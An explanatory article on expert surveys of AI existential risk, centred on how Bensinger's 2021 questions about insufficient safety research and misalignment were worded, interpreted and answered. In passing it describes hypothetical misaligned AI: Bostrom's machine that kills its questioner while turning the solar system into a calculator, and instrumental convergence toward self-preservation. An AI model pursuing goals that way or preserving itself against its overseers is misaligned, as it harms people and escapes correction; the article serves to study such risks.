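# Survey Questions on Insufficient Technical Safety Research as a Cause of AI Catastrophe

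## How surveys ask about the probability and causes of AI catastrophe

Many of the figures cited in debates about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) come from surveys of expert opinion. No AI catastrophe of the relevant size has happened, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from past cases and instead ask people in the field for their own probabilities. One series of these surveys began in 2016 and ran for a fourth time in 2024. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes the series' methods.

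Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask how likely it is. Far fewer ask what would cause it, and in particular how much of the risk comes from humanity doing too little technical safety research. Rob Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put that question directly to people working on long-term AI risk. Interpreting the answers requires a few definitions and some knowledge of how surveys turn respondents' guesses into published percentages.

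### Catastrophe, misalignment and safety research

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome when it happens. The clearest case is extinction, and the definition also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have had. Bostrom contrasts these outcomes with a world war fought with conventional weapons, which would be horrible but which humanity could recover from.

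Some surveys ask about outcomes broader than human extinction. AI Impacts asks about extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Bensinger's questions are about the future being drastically less valuable than it could have been. A respondent who answers 10% may therefore not mean a 10% chance that everyone dies. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction.

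Misalignment is one route to such an outcome. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and misalignment as its propensity to use them in ways that conflict with them. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an early example in which people tell a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who posed the question.

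According to the glossary, whose intentions count depends on the context, and they may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. It defines misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. It separates this from misuse, where a user directs the system to do harm, and from mistakes, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Its fourth category, structural risks, covers harm that arises among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault.

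Under Bensinger's wording, a system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people deploying it wanted or intended. An AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's plan is therefore not misaligned, even if the result is an existential catastrophe. Respondents' probability of catastrophe from misalignment should thus be lower than their probability of catastrophe from AI in general, unless they think the other routes are negligible.

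Bensinger defined technical AI safety research for his respondents as good-quality technical work on making sure that highly capable AI systems have reliably good long-run results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international list from July 2026, gives examples of what the field works on, including ways to assess the risk that humans lose control of a system, specify the system's purpose, build it accordingly, and verify that it works as specified.

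Governance work concerns rules and institutions, including companies' voluntary policies and laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want effective governance as well. Technical and governance work can overlap. A test for dangerous capabilities is technical research, but it becomes part of governance once a regulator requires companies to run it. The definitions also leave unclear how to classify a disaster in which researchers found a safe method and a company ignored it. Bensinger's survey had separate boxes for technical research and for governance or strategy research, and respondents could tick both.

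### From a hunch to a percentage

Surveys can let respondents give any probability or ask them to choose from a set of ranges. AI Impacts lets them give any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put one of the AI Impacts questions to the audience of a public lecture at Harvard and offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", because a general audience can choose a range quickly. To compute averages, the paper replaced each range with its midpoint, so any answer between 20% and 40% counted as 30%. A change from 21% to 39% therefore did not register, while a change from 39% to 41% counted as a rise of 20 points. The ranges are also poorly suited to AI researchers, whose median answer to the original question was 5%, the boundary between the two lowest ranges. The lowest range does not distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from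 a 4% chance.

Asking respondents to fill in a blank also has a weakness, because people with little practice in small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that rounding cannot explain the many answers well above 5%. This is a good response to the concern about rounding, but a weaker one to the concern that a question's format suggests a scale to people who don't already have one in mind.

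The choice of summary statistic can matter as much as the answers. If five respondents write 1%, 3%, 5%, 11% and 80%, the mean (the sum divided by five) is 20% and the median (the middle answer in order of size) is 5%. Four of the five gave a number below the mean. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 10% and the median would stay at 5%.

Real answers have this lopsided shape. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the AI Impacts question that Kestin and Soares borrowed, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean gives more weight to the minority who gave high probabilities, which is reasonable if they may be right. A gap between one survey's mean and another's median does not show that respondents to the two surveys disagree.

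Surveys also differ in whether every respondent gets every question. Bensinger had each person answer both of his questions. The AI Impacts questionnaire covers many topics, so it assigns questions at random, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and random assignment makes them representative of the other respondents. The smaller counts therefore come mostly from the assignment, though critics have taken them as a sign that people skipped awkward questions.

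Giving each question to a different random group loses information about how individuals compare the questions, though. Suppose three people answer 10%, 20% and 30% to question A and, in the same order, 30%, 10% and 20% to question B. The median is 20% for both, so if A and B had gone to separate groups with these results, a reader might well conclude that respondents saw no difference between the questions. Yet all three saw a difference and disagreed about its direction. Detecting this requires asking the same people both questions. The drawback is that someone who has just answered 10% may adjust the next answer to fit it, which random assignment avoids.

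Small changes in wording can change survey answers substantially, even when the respondents come from the same pool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives an example from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Part of the delay is sensible, since firms need time to adopt what machines can do, but adoption probably doesn't explain all of it. Because wording can matter this much, AI Impacts asks about the same thing in several wordings and publishes all the results.

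### Two kinds of expert

The experts come from two populations. AI Impacts writes to people who have published at leading AI venues, which since 2023 have been five conferences and a journal. That year it contacted around 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) drew on a similarly broad population and had answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%, though AI Impacts runs a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge. People in these samples know how AI systems work, but most have not studied catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

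The other population is the small group of specialists in AI safety and governance. Bensinger's survey reached about 117 people at a few organisations, such as OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Specialists in AI risk have long tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other AI researchers. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–2014 survey in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, against around 7% for ordinary technical researchers. One explanation is that people who think the danger is negligible seldom make a career of preventing it. Another is that specialists know the arguments better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence,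 the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. This correlation could mean that the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or that only people who are already worried seek them out.

Refusals can distort the broad surveys too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If enough people like him stay away, the remaining answers lean towards alarm. AI Impacts points out in reply that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave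 the same 5% median as everybody else. This is fairly good evidence that the median is not biased, but the mean could still be, because if the most interested tenth of respondents gave answers 50 percentage points above the rest, they would raise it by five points.

Pooling the answers cannot fix all of these problems. If 100 specialists average 40% and 900 paper authors average 15%, the combined average is 17.5%. With 900 specialists and 100 authors, it would be 37.5%. The result depends mostly on how many people from each group were invited. The questions usually differ as well. In a comment on *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a reader who keeps a database of published estimates warned that most of them are not directly comparable, because people define the outcome differently and attach different caveats.

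### Total, mechanism and omission

Even within one population, a question about the probability of a bad outcome can be about the total probability, how that total divides among mechanisms, or how much of it is due to an omission. Suppose an engineer gives an old bridge a 10% chance of collapse within fifty years. She can divide that total by the physical mechanism of collapse, such as corrosion, a flood that scours the foundations, or a collision with a ship. She can also estimate how much of the 10% exists because the owner pays for too few inspections, which requires estimating how likely the same bridge would be to collapse if it were thoroughly inspected.

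| Mechanism | Chance of collapse with few inspections | Part that thorough inspections would prevent | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Flood damage to the foundations | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Collision with a ship | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In these invented figures, corrosion accounts for six points and missing inspections for five, and neither amount includes all of the other. Inspectors would also catch some flood damage, but they couldn't reach all of the corrosion, and some owners would ignore their reports. If each collapse has only one mechanism, the points for the mechanisms add up to the total, but the points for omissions need not. If a neglected weight limit accounts for another six points, the two omissions come to eleven points out of ten, because either precaution alone would have prevented some of the same collapses. The size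 of an omission also depends on the comparison, since "thorough" inspection might mean every year or every week.

The total risk from AI is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe by any route. Misalignment and misuse are mechanisms that could cause one, while too little technical safety research is an omission. The risk from too little research overlaps heavily with the risk from misalignment, since much of the research aims to make systems do what people intend. But the two risks differ, because misalignment might cause a catastrophe that no amount of research could have prevented, and research might avert some catastrophes unrelated to misalignment.

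The engineer's 10% already assumed a schedule of inspections, whether or not anyone asked her about it. A researcher who writes 5% for AI catastrophe is likewise assuming some amount of safety research. Two people can both write 5%, one because she thinks the problem is very hard but expects an enormous effort to solve it, the other because he thinks it is easy and expects hardly any effort. They would give quite different answers if someone asked how much a larger effort could achieve.

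Sarma and colleagues similarly object that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, about whether a given action would change that chance, so they recommend conditional questions. Kestin and Soares did include a condition, telling respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference, and they suspect that this raised the answers. Their condition doesn't specify the amount of safety research. Any estimate of the total probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about how much safety research people will do, how good it will be and whether it will come in time, but most surveys have no question about that guess.

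## What the 2021 question on insufficient technical research asks

Bensinger's survey came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site that many people working on AI risk use. The argument began with *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios that satisfied all six premises of its case for worrying about misaligned AI. This implied about 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by then, which Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found hard to believe.

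Bensinger also complained more broadly that people in the effective altruism movement kept publishing lower probabilities than specialists privately held. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. He contrasted that range with his own prediction from the same year about AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university centres. He expected at least 80% of them to give more than a 10% probability that "the research community will fail to solve one or more technical AI safety problems" and that a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value would follow.

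Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, asked whether Bensinger wanted to bet on that, and doubted that it had been true even in 2017. Carlsmith said it was in some tension with what he knew of researchers outside MIRI. He wanted more public data, especially data that split the probability into the factors behind it. Bensinger and Shah moved the discussion to email. The survey opened on 3 May, three days after Bensinger's first comment.

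Bensinger originally planned to ask only the insufficient-research question, and only of technical safety researchers. Shah suggested including people who work on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman commented on the phrasing and proposed adding something like the misalignment question. Bensinger thought both additions were good and made them. Shulman's was probably more valuable, because an answer to the insufficient-research question is hard to interpret alone.

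### The wording and the three notes

Both questions asked how likely the respondent thought it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause in the insufficient-research question was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the misalignment question it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Neither question set a date, whereas Carlsmith's estimate stopped at 2070. Neither question was conditional on anyone building AGI, so a respondent who doubted that it would ever arrive should have answered lower. One person who answered about 2% to both questions added that doubt about AGI was not the reason, since they put the chance of humans achieving it at about 94%.

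"Not doing enough" could mean not doing enough to prevent the catastrophe. On that reading, almost any catastrophe could count, since some imaginable piece of knowledge would have prevented it. The second of Bensinger's three notes on the question addresses this problem.

Note A defines technical AI safety research to include only good-quality work, so humanity could publish thousands of poor papers and still not do enough of it.

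In Note B, respondents were asked to compare our future with that of an "(otherwise maximally similar) world" in which humanity puts "a huge civilizational effort" into technical AI safety. Bensinger suggested imagining that whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a human mind on a computer, lets someone gather ten thousand top researchers well before AGI arrives. The researchers, well managed and coordinated, work on safety for 200 subjective years. The years are subjective because emulated minds could run faster than biological ones and do 200 years of thinking in less calendar time. The scenario assumes that the technology somehow changes nothing else about the world.

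Ten thousand people working for 200 years is two million researcher-years. A field of 1,000 people working for twenty years would do 20,000 researcher-years of work, a hundredth of that. The comparison world therefore has far more research than anyone could expect from a generous increase in funding. But its researchers are still human, and Bensinger ruled out a comparison with a world in which God hands humanity "the Optimal, Inhumanly Perfect Program". The question therefore doesn't cover a catastrophe that could be prevented only by a safe design that even two million researcher-years would not find. He did allow respondents to think that the two comparisons are equivalent in practice.

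Before Bensinger published the results, a forum reader tried the insufficient-research question and answered 2.5%, taking it to be about futures in which too little research was the key reason for the loss. After reading Note B, the reader changed the answer to 4%. The note's comparison includes more futures, because a lack of research can be one of several reasons for a disaster that a huge research effort would still have prevented.

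Note C explains why there are two questions. Someone might give a lower number for the insufficient-research question than for the misalignment question because they expect significant risk from misalignment even in worlds that made the enormous research effort.

### Two opposite reasons for a low answer

With Note B, the insufficient-research question is about the probability that our future goes drastically wrong and the comparison world's future goes well. (Strictly, Note B only requires our future to be drastically worse than the comparison world's, so human extinction here would count even if the comparison world kept only a fair part of its potential.) This probability is the chance that our future goes wrong, multiplied by the share of those cases in which the comparison world does well. Three imaginary respondents illustrate how the product varies.

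| What the respondent believes | Chance our future goes drastically wrong | Share of those cases in which the comparison world goes well | Answer to the insufficient-research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research will probably be enough | 4% | One half | 2% |
| Hardly any amount of research would be enough | 80% | One in forty | 2% |
| The problem is hard, but a huge effort would probably solve it | 40% | Three quarters | 30% |

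The first two respondents give the same answer but hold very different views. One expects things to go well, while the other expects a catastrophe that ten thousand emulated researchers would not prevent, and might want to stop AI development altogether. A survey that asked only this question would place both at the optimistic end of the chart, so anyone who read the chart as a measure of worry would badly misjudge the second respondent.

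A high answer is easier to interpret because the answer is a product of two fractions, neither of which can be smaller than the result. Someone who answers 90% must think that catastrophe is at least 90% likely and that a huge research effort would avert at least 90% of those catastrophes.

People in the field disagree widely about how hard the problem is. The 2026 post *how hard a problem is alignment* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five categories of difficulty, one of them named after the Apollo programme, and suggests that disagreement over the right category explains much of the variation among experts. People near the middle of such a scale should give the highest answers to the insufficient-research question, because they think the problem is too hard for the effort they expect but solvable with a much larger one. People at both ends should give low answers.

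Respondents could also misread the question by assuming that humanity does too little research and then estimating the chance of catastrophe. After the results came out, one reader wondered whether some of the highest answers came from this mistake. Another replied that they knew at least one person in the field whose probability really was as high as those answers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity does less research than the problem needs, and an 80% chance of catastrophe if so. They should answer 40%, but this misreading would lead them to answer 80%. Note B makes the mistake less likely, because hardly anyone expects our world to match the comparison world's two million researcher-years. Assuming too little research therefore barely changes the answer. But a respondent who skipped the notes could easily have made the mistake.

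### Hard cases from the respondents

Several respondents used the survey's comment box to explain how they had understood the wording, and their readings moved their answers in a predictable direction. The answer to the insufficient-research question rises if the comparison world is safer, because more of our catastrophes then count as ones that research would have prevented, and falls if that world is more like ours. In the pairs below, the first number is the answer to the insufficient-research question and the second is the answer to the misalignment question.

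An OpenAI researcher who answered (0.15, 0.3) asked whether technical safety research means only work done before AGI, separately from building it, or also includes work done while building it. The respondent would feel much more optimistic if 10,000 top researchers spent 200 years carefully building the first AGI than if they spent 200 years on research and then handed "some kind of blueprint" to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. The respondent based their answers on the blueprint version, which fits Bensinger's note placing the 200 years well before AGI. Under the other version, the first answer would have been about 0.3 instead of 0.15.

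A similar problem arises with safety research that people do but don't use. One respondent, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI or elsewhere at Berkeley, answered (0.68, 0.63) and counted worlds where some people do enough safety research "but others don't know/care/apply it correctly", which raises the answer. Under the exact reading, only some of these worlds count. If a company causes a disaster because it has never heard of a safe method, the disaster counts, because a huge effort would probably have produced a method so well known and easy to use that the company would have adopted it. If the company knows about the method and doesn't care, the disaster doesn't count, because it would probably have happened even with a huge effort. The respondent may have had good reason to think that most cases are of the first kind, but the comment doesn't distinguish between them.

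Some respondents doubted that the rest of the world could stay the same. One who answered (0.25, 0.3) reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for a massive research project would also be willing to give up some competitiveness and efficiency in its AI systems. The respondent thought this alone would remove most of the risk, so the two answers should be close together. Bensinger's example does not require this willingness, because emulated researchers working at high speed need not delay anybody. But his more general phrase, "a huge civilizational effort", does suggest a society that takes the problem seriously. A respondent who pictured that society would credit research with safety that partly comes from caution, and would give a higher answer.

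The respondent who answered (0.2, 0.2) had a similar worry about governance. They thought that a world making a tremendous effort on technical safety would also put far more into governance and ethics, and were unsure how to treat this as a confounder. Note B seems to exclude the extra governance, since it says the comparison world is otherwise as similar to ours as possible. But that wording could allow changes that would inevitably come with such an effort. Including them makes the comparison world safer and the answer higher, so a respondent who excludes them might give a lower number than a colleague with identical views about AI.

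What counts as "technical" also matters. Someone who answered (0.6, 0.8) said that the first number might rise if the term included philosophy, such as decision theory and ethics, and social science, such as economics. Note A doesn't settle this, because it describes the research by its goal without defining "technical". The reader who changed from 2.5% to 4% thought that ten thousand researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and that if told to stick to technical work, they would work on those problems anyway and call it technical. If that is right, respondents who took the emulation example literally were already counting a good deal of philosophy and political science.

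Not every respondent took Note B literally. A MIRI researcher who answered (0.5, 0.7) imagined alignment research going "much better" than it otherwise would, rather than an ideal effort by the whole civilisation. A smaller effort would prevent fewer catastrophes, so the researcher's 0.5 is probably lower than it would have been under Note B, though the researcher didn't say by how much.

### How much loss is "drastic"

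The respondent who raised the governance problem also found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing. The phrase could describe a great future, far better than the present, that could still have been drastically better, or it could mean that we destroy the world. The respondent gave an answer between the higher one they would have given for the first meaning alone and the lower one they would have given for the second.

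One reader of the results asked whether the loss was relative or absolute, since a tiny fraction of an astronomically large future is still an enormous amount. Bensinger said he meant a large relative loss, and noted that every respondent could see the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI". He would call losing 10% of the galaxies we could reach an existential catastrophe, but not losing 0.1%. Another reader pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where most of our potential is gone and very little remains.

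The choice of threshold could greatly change some respondents' answers. A respondent might see a 10% chance that AI destroys nearly everything of value, and a separate 20% chance that the future is good but loses a third of its potential value. That respondent would put the probability of a drastic loss at 30% under Bensinger's threshold but only 10% under Ord's. Bensinger left the term vague on purpose because he thought catastrophes from AGI would mostly lose at least 98% of the future's value, in which case the exact threshold would make little difference. He later said he might include a number if he ran the survey again. Another reader suggested asking the question at several thresholds from 1% to 99%, which would have shown how many respondents shared Bensinger's assumption.

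### What the deployers wanted

The misalignment question had ambiguities of its own, and three respondents said what their answer would have been under another reading.

- A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), who answered (0.48, 0.56), had taken the phrase about deployers' intentions to mean AI systems doing things that are bad for the overall value of the future. The literal wording is different, because deployers may have bad intentions, in which case an AI that ignored them could improve matters. Read literally, the second answer would be about 0.38.
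- A MIRI researcher who answered (0.98, 0.96) saw a large chance that the people deploying AI would not care what happened. The respondent still counted the resulting deaths as unintended, on the grounds that even careless people would have expected something other than instant death. Without that, the 0.96 might fall to 0.85.
- A strategy researcher at FHI, who answered (0.1, 0.5), noticed that the best futures might require advanced AI that broadly does what we want. If humanity never builds such systems, it misses those futures, and the misalignment question is then true in a rather empty sense. On the narrowest plausible reading the 0.5 would be about 0.15.

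The stricter reading gives a lower number in all three cases, and the third respondent's number drops by more than two thirds. Another MIRI researcher, who answered (0.8, 0.7), said a lot depends on whether "wanted" refers to what people value now or to what they would value after reflection. An AI that does exactly what its deployers ask today might produce a future they would later regret. That counts as misalignment only in the second sense, so the answer should be higher under that reading.

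The misalignment question also lacks an explicit comparison. The respondent who wanted to know about philosophy asked whether to compare the default future with one in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want, or to compare that second future with one in which humanity makes a serious effort on alignment. This person chose the first comparison, which is more natural because the question is about a mechanism, not an omission. Note B applied only to the insufficient-research question, and the misalignment question had no equivalent note.

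### Failing to solve a problem and not doing enough

Bensinger considered his 2017 claim reasonably close to the insufficient-research question, and used the answers to that question to test his prediction, which turned out to be wrong. The difference in wording may affect the test, because "will fail to solve" in the 2017 claim covers every failure, including failure at something impossible. Suppose making AGI safe would take twenty million researcher-years, ten times the effort in the comparison world. The research community will fail, and if catastrophe follows, the 2017 claim is true. But the catastrophe also happens in the comparison world, so it doesn't raise the answer to the 2021 question.

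If researchers solve every technical problem but companies ignore the solutions because they are expensive, the 2017 claim is false. The resulting disaster may still count under the 2021 question, since two million researcher-years might have made the solutions cheap enough to adopt. Even catastrophes unrelated to AI can count if a huge effort would have prevented them, and one respondent included nuclear war and climate change.

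It is hard to say which difference is larger across the whole field, but the first is very large for anyone who thinks the problem is close to unsolvable. The second respondent in the table above, who expects catastrophe with 80% probability and attributes little of that risk to a lack of effort, could give the 2017 claim nearly 80% and the 2021 question 2%. Under Bensinger's test, that person would have counted as evidence against his prediction, even though their probability for the 2017 claim would be far above the 10% that the prediction required.

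## What researchers answered in 2021, and why their two answers differ

Bensinger sent his two questions to about 117 people in May 2021. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He also asked representatives at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk) to pass the survey on to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The survey ran from 3 to 26 May, though some people didn't receive it until the 17th. Forty-four people replied, about 38%.

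The figure of 117 recipients is approximate, as Bensinger explains in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. CHAI's representative gave a number from memory. FHI's representative shared the survey broadly and thought five to eight recipients might not qualify. Barnes posted it in an OpenAI chat channel of 85 people, told them to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many of them fitted it.

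Of the 44 respondents, 26 said they had done a lot of technical safety research, ten said they had done a lot of governance or strategy research, and two said they had done a lot of both. The other six ticked neither box. None of the 27 people who named an affiliation named DeepMind, so either nobody there replied or those who did left the field blank.

Bensinger did not plan to analyse the data himself, but he published the answers in a spreadsheet without names. The counts, ratios and group averages below are new calculations from that spreadsheet, except those credited to him. They exclude one respondent who gave ranges instead of single numbers (0.1 to 0.5 for the insufficient-research question and 0.1 to 0.9 for the misalignment question), leaving 43 people.

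### The averages and the spread

The mean answer was about 30% to the insufficient-research question and about 40% to the misalignment question. The medians were 20% and 30%. Respondents disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 1.9% to 98% on the first question and from 2% to 98% on the second. The middle half of answers fell between 10% and 50% on insufficient research, and between 15% and 63% on misalignment. Eleven people answered at least 50% to the first question, and sixteen answered 10% or less.

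Some of the disagreement follows the organisations people worked for.

| Stated affiliation | People | Insufficient research, mean | Insufficient research, median | Misalignment, mean | Misalignment, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 17.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
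| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 12.5% | 21% | 26% |
| None given | 16 | 33% | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 43 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The groups are so small that one person can change a row completely. The two CHAI respondents answered (0.1, 0.15) and (0.68, 0.63), with the answer on insufficient research first. The two questions have the same average, but neither respondent's answers were close to it. At MIRI, the mean is higher for misalignment while the median is higher for insufficient research, which can easily happen with five people.

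MIRI's five respondents, however, gave much higher answers than the others. They are 12% of the sample but contribute 27% of the total behind the 30% mean for insufficient research. Without them, that mean falls to 25% and the mean for misalignment falls to 35%. The median for insufficient research falls from 20% to 15%, while the median for misalignment stays at 30%. The remaining sample may still include MIRI staff, since sixteen people named no affiliation.

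Technical researchers were more worried than strategy researchers. Respondents who ticked only the technical box gave median answers of 22.5% on insufficient research and 35% on misalignment, compared with 12% and 16.5% for those who ticked only the strategy box. Some of the gap comes from MIRI, because four of its five respondents are in the technical group, but without those four the technical median on insufficient research is still 20%.

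The results were higher than some well-informed observers expected. Bensinger published the questions a few days before the answers, in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, and invited guesses. The reader who had changed their own answer from 2.5% to 4% predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% for the insufficient-research question. They expected a mean of 40% from MIRI and 7% from everyone else. Bensinger replied that the real figures were 70% for MIRI and about 18.7% among those who named another affiliation. Another reader's guess was much closer but still too low, at an average of around 20% for both questions, perhaps 15% for the first and 30% for the second.

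### Two answers from the same person

Because Bensinger put both questions to everybody, it is possible to see how each person ranked the two risks.

| Answer on insufficient research, compared with the same person's answer on misalignment | People |
|---|---|
| Higher | 5 |
| The same | 9 |
| Lower, but more than half as large | 17 |
| Exactly half as large | 5 |
| Less than half as large | 7 |

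Twenty-nine of the 43 respondents gave the lower of their two answers to the question about insufficient research. The median ratio of that answer to the other was about 0.83, and 25 people's answers were within five percentage points of each other. Dividing one published median by the other gives a ratio of 0.67, which overstates how far apart a typical person's answers were.

The ratio hardly depended on how worried people were. Its median was 0.85 among the eighteen who gave misalignment at least a 50% chance and 0.83 among the rest. The most pessimistic respondents, three people who answered above 90% to both questions, must also have been among the most optimistic about what a huge research effort could achieve.

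Each answer is the sum of two probabilities, and the two answers share one of them. The answer on misalignment covers misalignment catastrophes that the comparison world's effort would prevent (probability A) and those that would happen anyway (the remaining risk, R). The answer on insufficient research also includes A, but instead of R it includes B, the probability of catastrophes unrelated to misalignment that the effort would prevent.

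- Answer on insufficient research = A + B
- Answer on misalignment = A + R
- Gap between them = R − B

A respondent whose first answer is lower than their second therefore thinks the remaining risk (R) is larger than the other risks that research would remove (B). Someone who gives equal answers may still think some risk would remain, because R and B may be the same size. The first answer divided by the second is the largest share of the misalignment risk that a respondent can consistently believe the effort would avert. For someone who answers (0.26, 0.66), that share is 39%, and if they assign any probability to B, they must believe the effort would avert less than that.

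### Why the first answer was usually lower

The MIRI researcher who answered (0.26, 0.66) gave three reasons for the gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the first transformative AI might implement the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might always reduce capability somewhat, so that competition leads to disaster. Or solving alignment might be impossible. All three belong to the remaining risk, but they need different responses. Laws or company policy could address the first, and an agreement between competitors could address the second. If the third is true, the only safe course is not to build such systems.

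The most common reason was concern about what happens after the research. An FHI strategy researcher who answered (0.1, 0.12) said that the people who build AGI might not act on the technical research. The MIRI researcher's first reason was the same, but that researcher's three reasons together produced a gap of 40 percentage points, compared with two for the FHI researcher. The OpenAI researcher who imagined handing over a blueprint shared this concern, as did an Open Philanthropy strategy researcher who answered (0.2, 0.5) and thought deployment-related work very important but did not count it as technical research.

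That last gap depends partly on how respondents classify work on deployment. Some of it, such as ways to monitor a running system, could fit Bensinger's definition of technical research. A respondent who included it would give a higher first answer than one who held the same views about AI but left it out.

The respondent with the largest gap between answers gave (0.2, 0.9). This person thought that humanity needs a major effort on a much broader set of things than technical safety research, and that enough research is "necessary but not sufficient". Research can be necessary even if its absence accounts for little of the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that things go well only if humanity both does enough research and governs AI well, and that each has an independent 20% chance of happening. Both happen 4% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 96%. Guaranteeing enough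 research would lower that chance by only 16 points, to 80%, because governance would still fail that often. Guaranteeing good governance would lower it by the same amount.

Unlike in the bridge example, the two omissions here add up to only 32 points out of 96, because neither remedy helps much without the other. Someone who gives a low answer to the insufficient-research question may therefore still think research is indispensable and want much more of it, along with much more of everything else.

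Another Open Philanthropy strategy researcher answered (0.15, 0.5). The 0.5 included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent and path-dependent for any robust success to have been available. If so, an AI could only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them, and no amount of research would change that. The respondent suspected that this was not a central example of a drastically less valuable future. Leaving it out would lower the 0.5 and shrink the gap between the two answers.

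These explanations matter for the published averages because five people, who each gave misalignment at least 30 points more than insufficient research, account for half of the ten-point difference between the two means. Among the other 38, the difference is less than six points. All five left comments that bear on the gap. Four of those comments appear above. The fifth is from the FHI strategy researcher who answered 0.1 for insufficient research and 0.5 for misalignment, but who put the second number at about 0.15 on the narrowest plausible reading, which would remove most of this person's gap.

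Six of the twelve people whose first answer was half the second or less gave no reason for the difference. They may have shared the MIRI researcher's worries, or they may have halved the number out of a general sense that research wouldn't fix everything.

### Why five people answered higher, and nine the same

Two of the five said they were counting catastrophes unrelated to misalignment. One answered (0.73, 0.7) and gave some weight to existential risks from AI that have technical solutions but are not about alignment. The other answered (0.1, 0.05) and was thinking of failures of coordination. This person found it plausible that such failures could lose an astronomical amount of value, and that a "really truly massive" effort could fix them even if the researchers could work only through technical AI research. Their examples included nuclear war, climate change and robust resistance to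 authoritarianism.

The person who answered (0.1, 0.05) said the second number was much better grounded than the first, and understandably did not really know what probability to assign to so many different things. To answer the first question as written, they had to estimate the chance of several unrelated disasters and then the chance that two million researcher-years of AI work would prevent each of them. Most respondents evidently did not attempt this, so their first answers are probably too low if one takes Bensinger's comparison literally.

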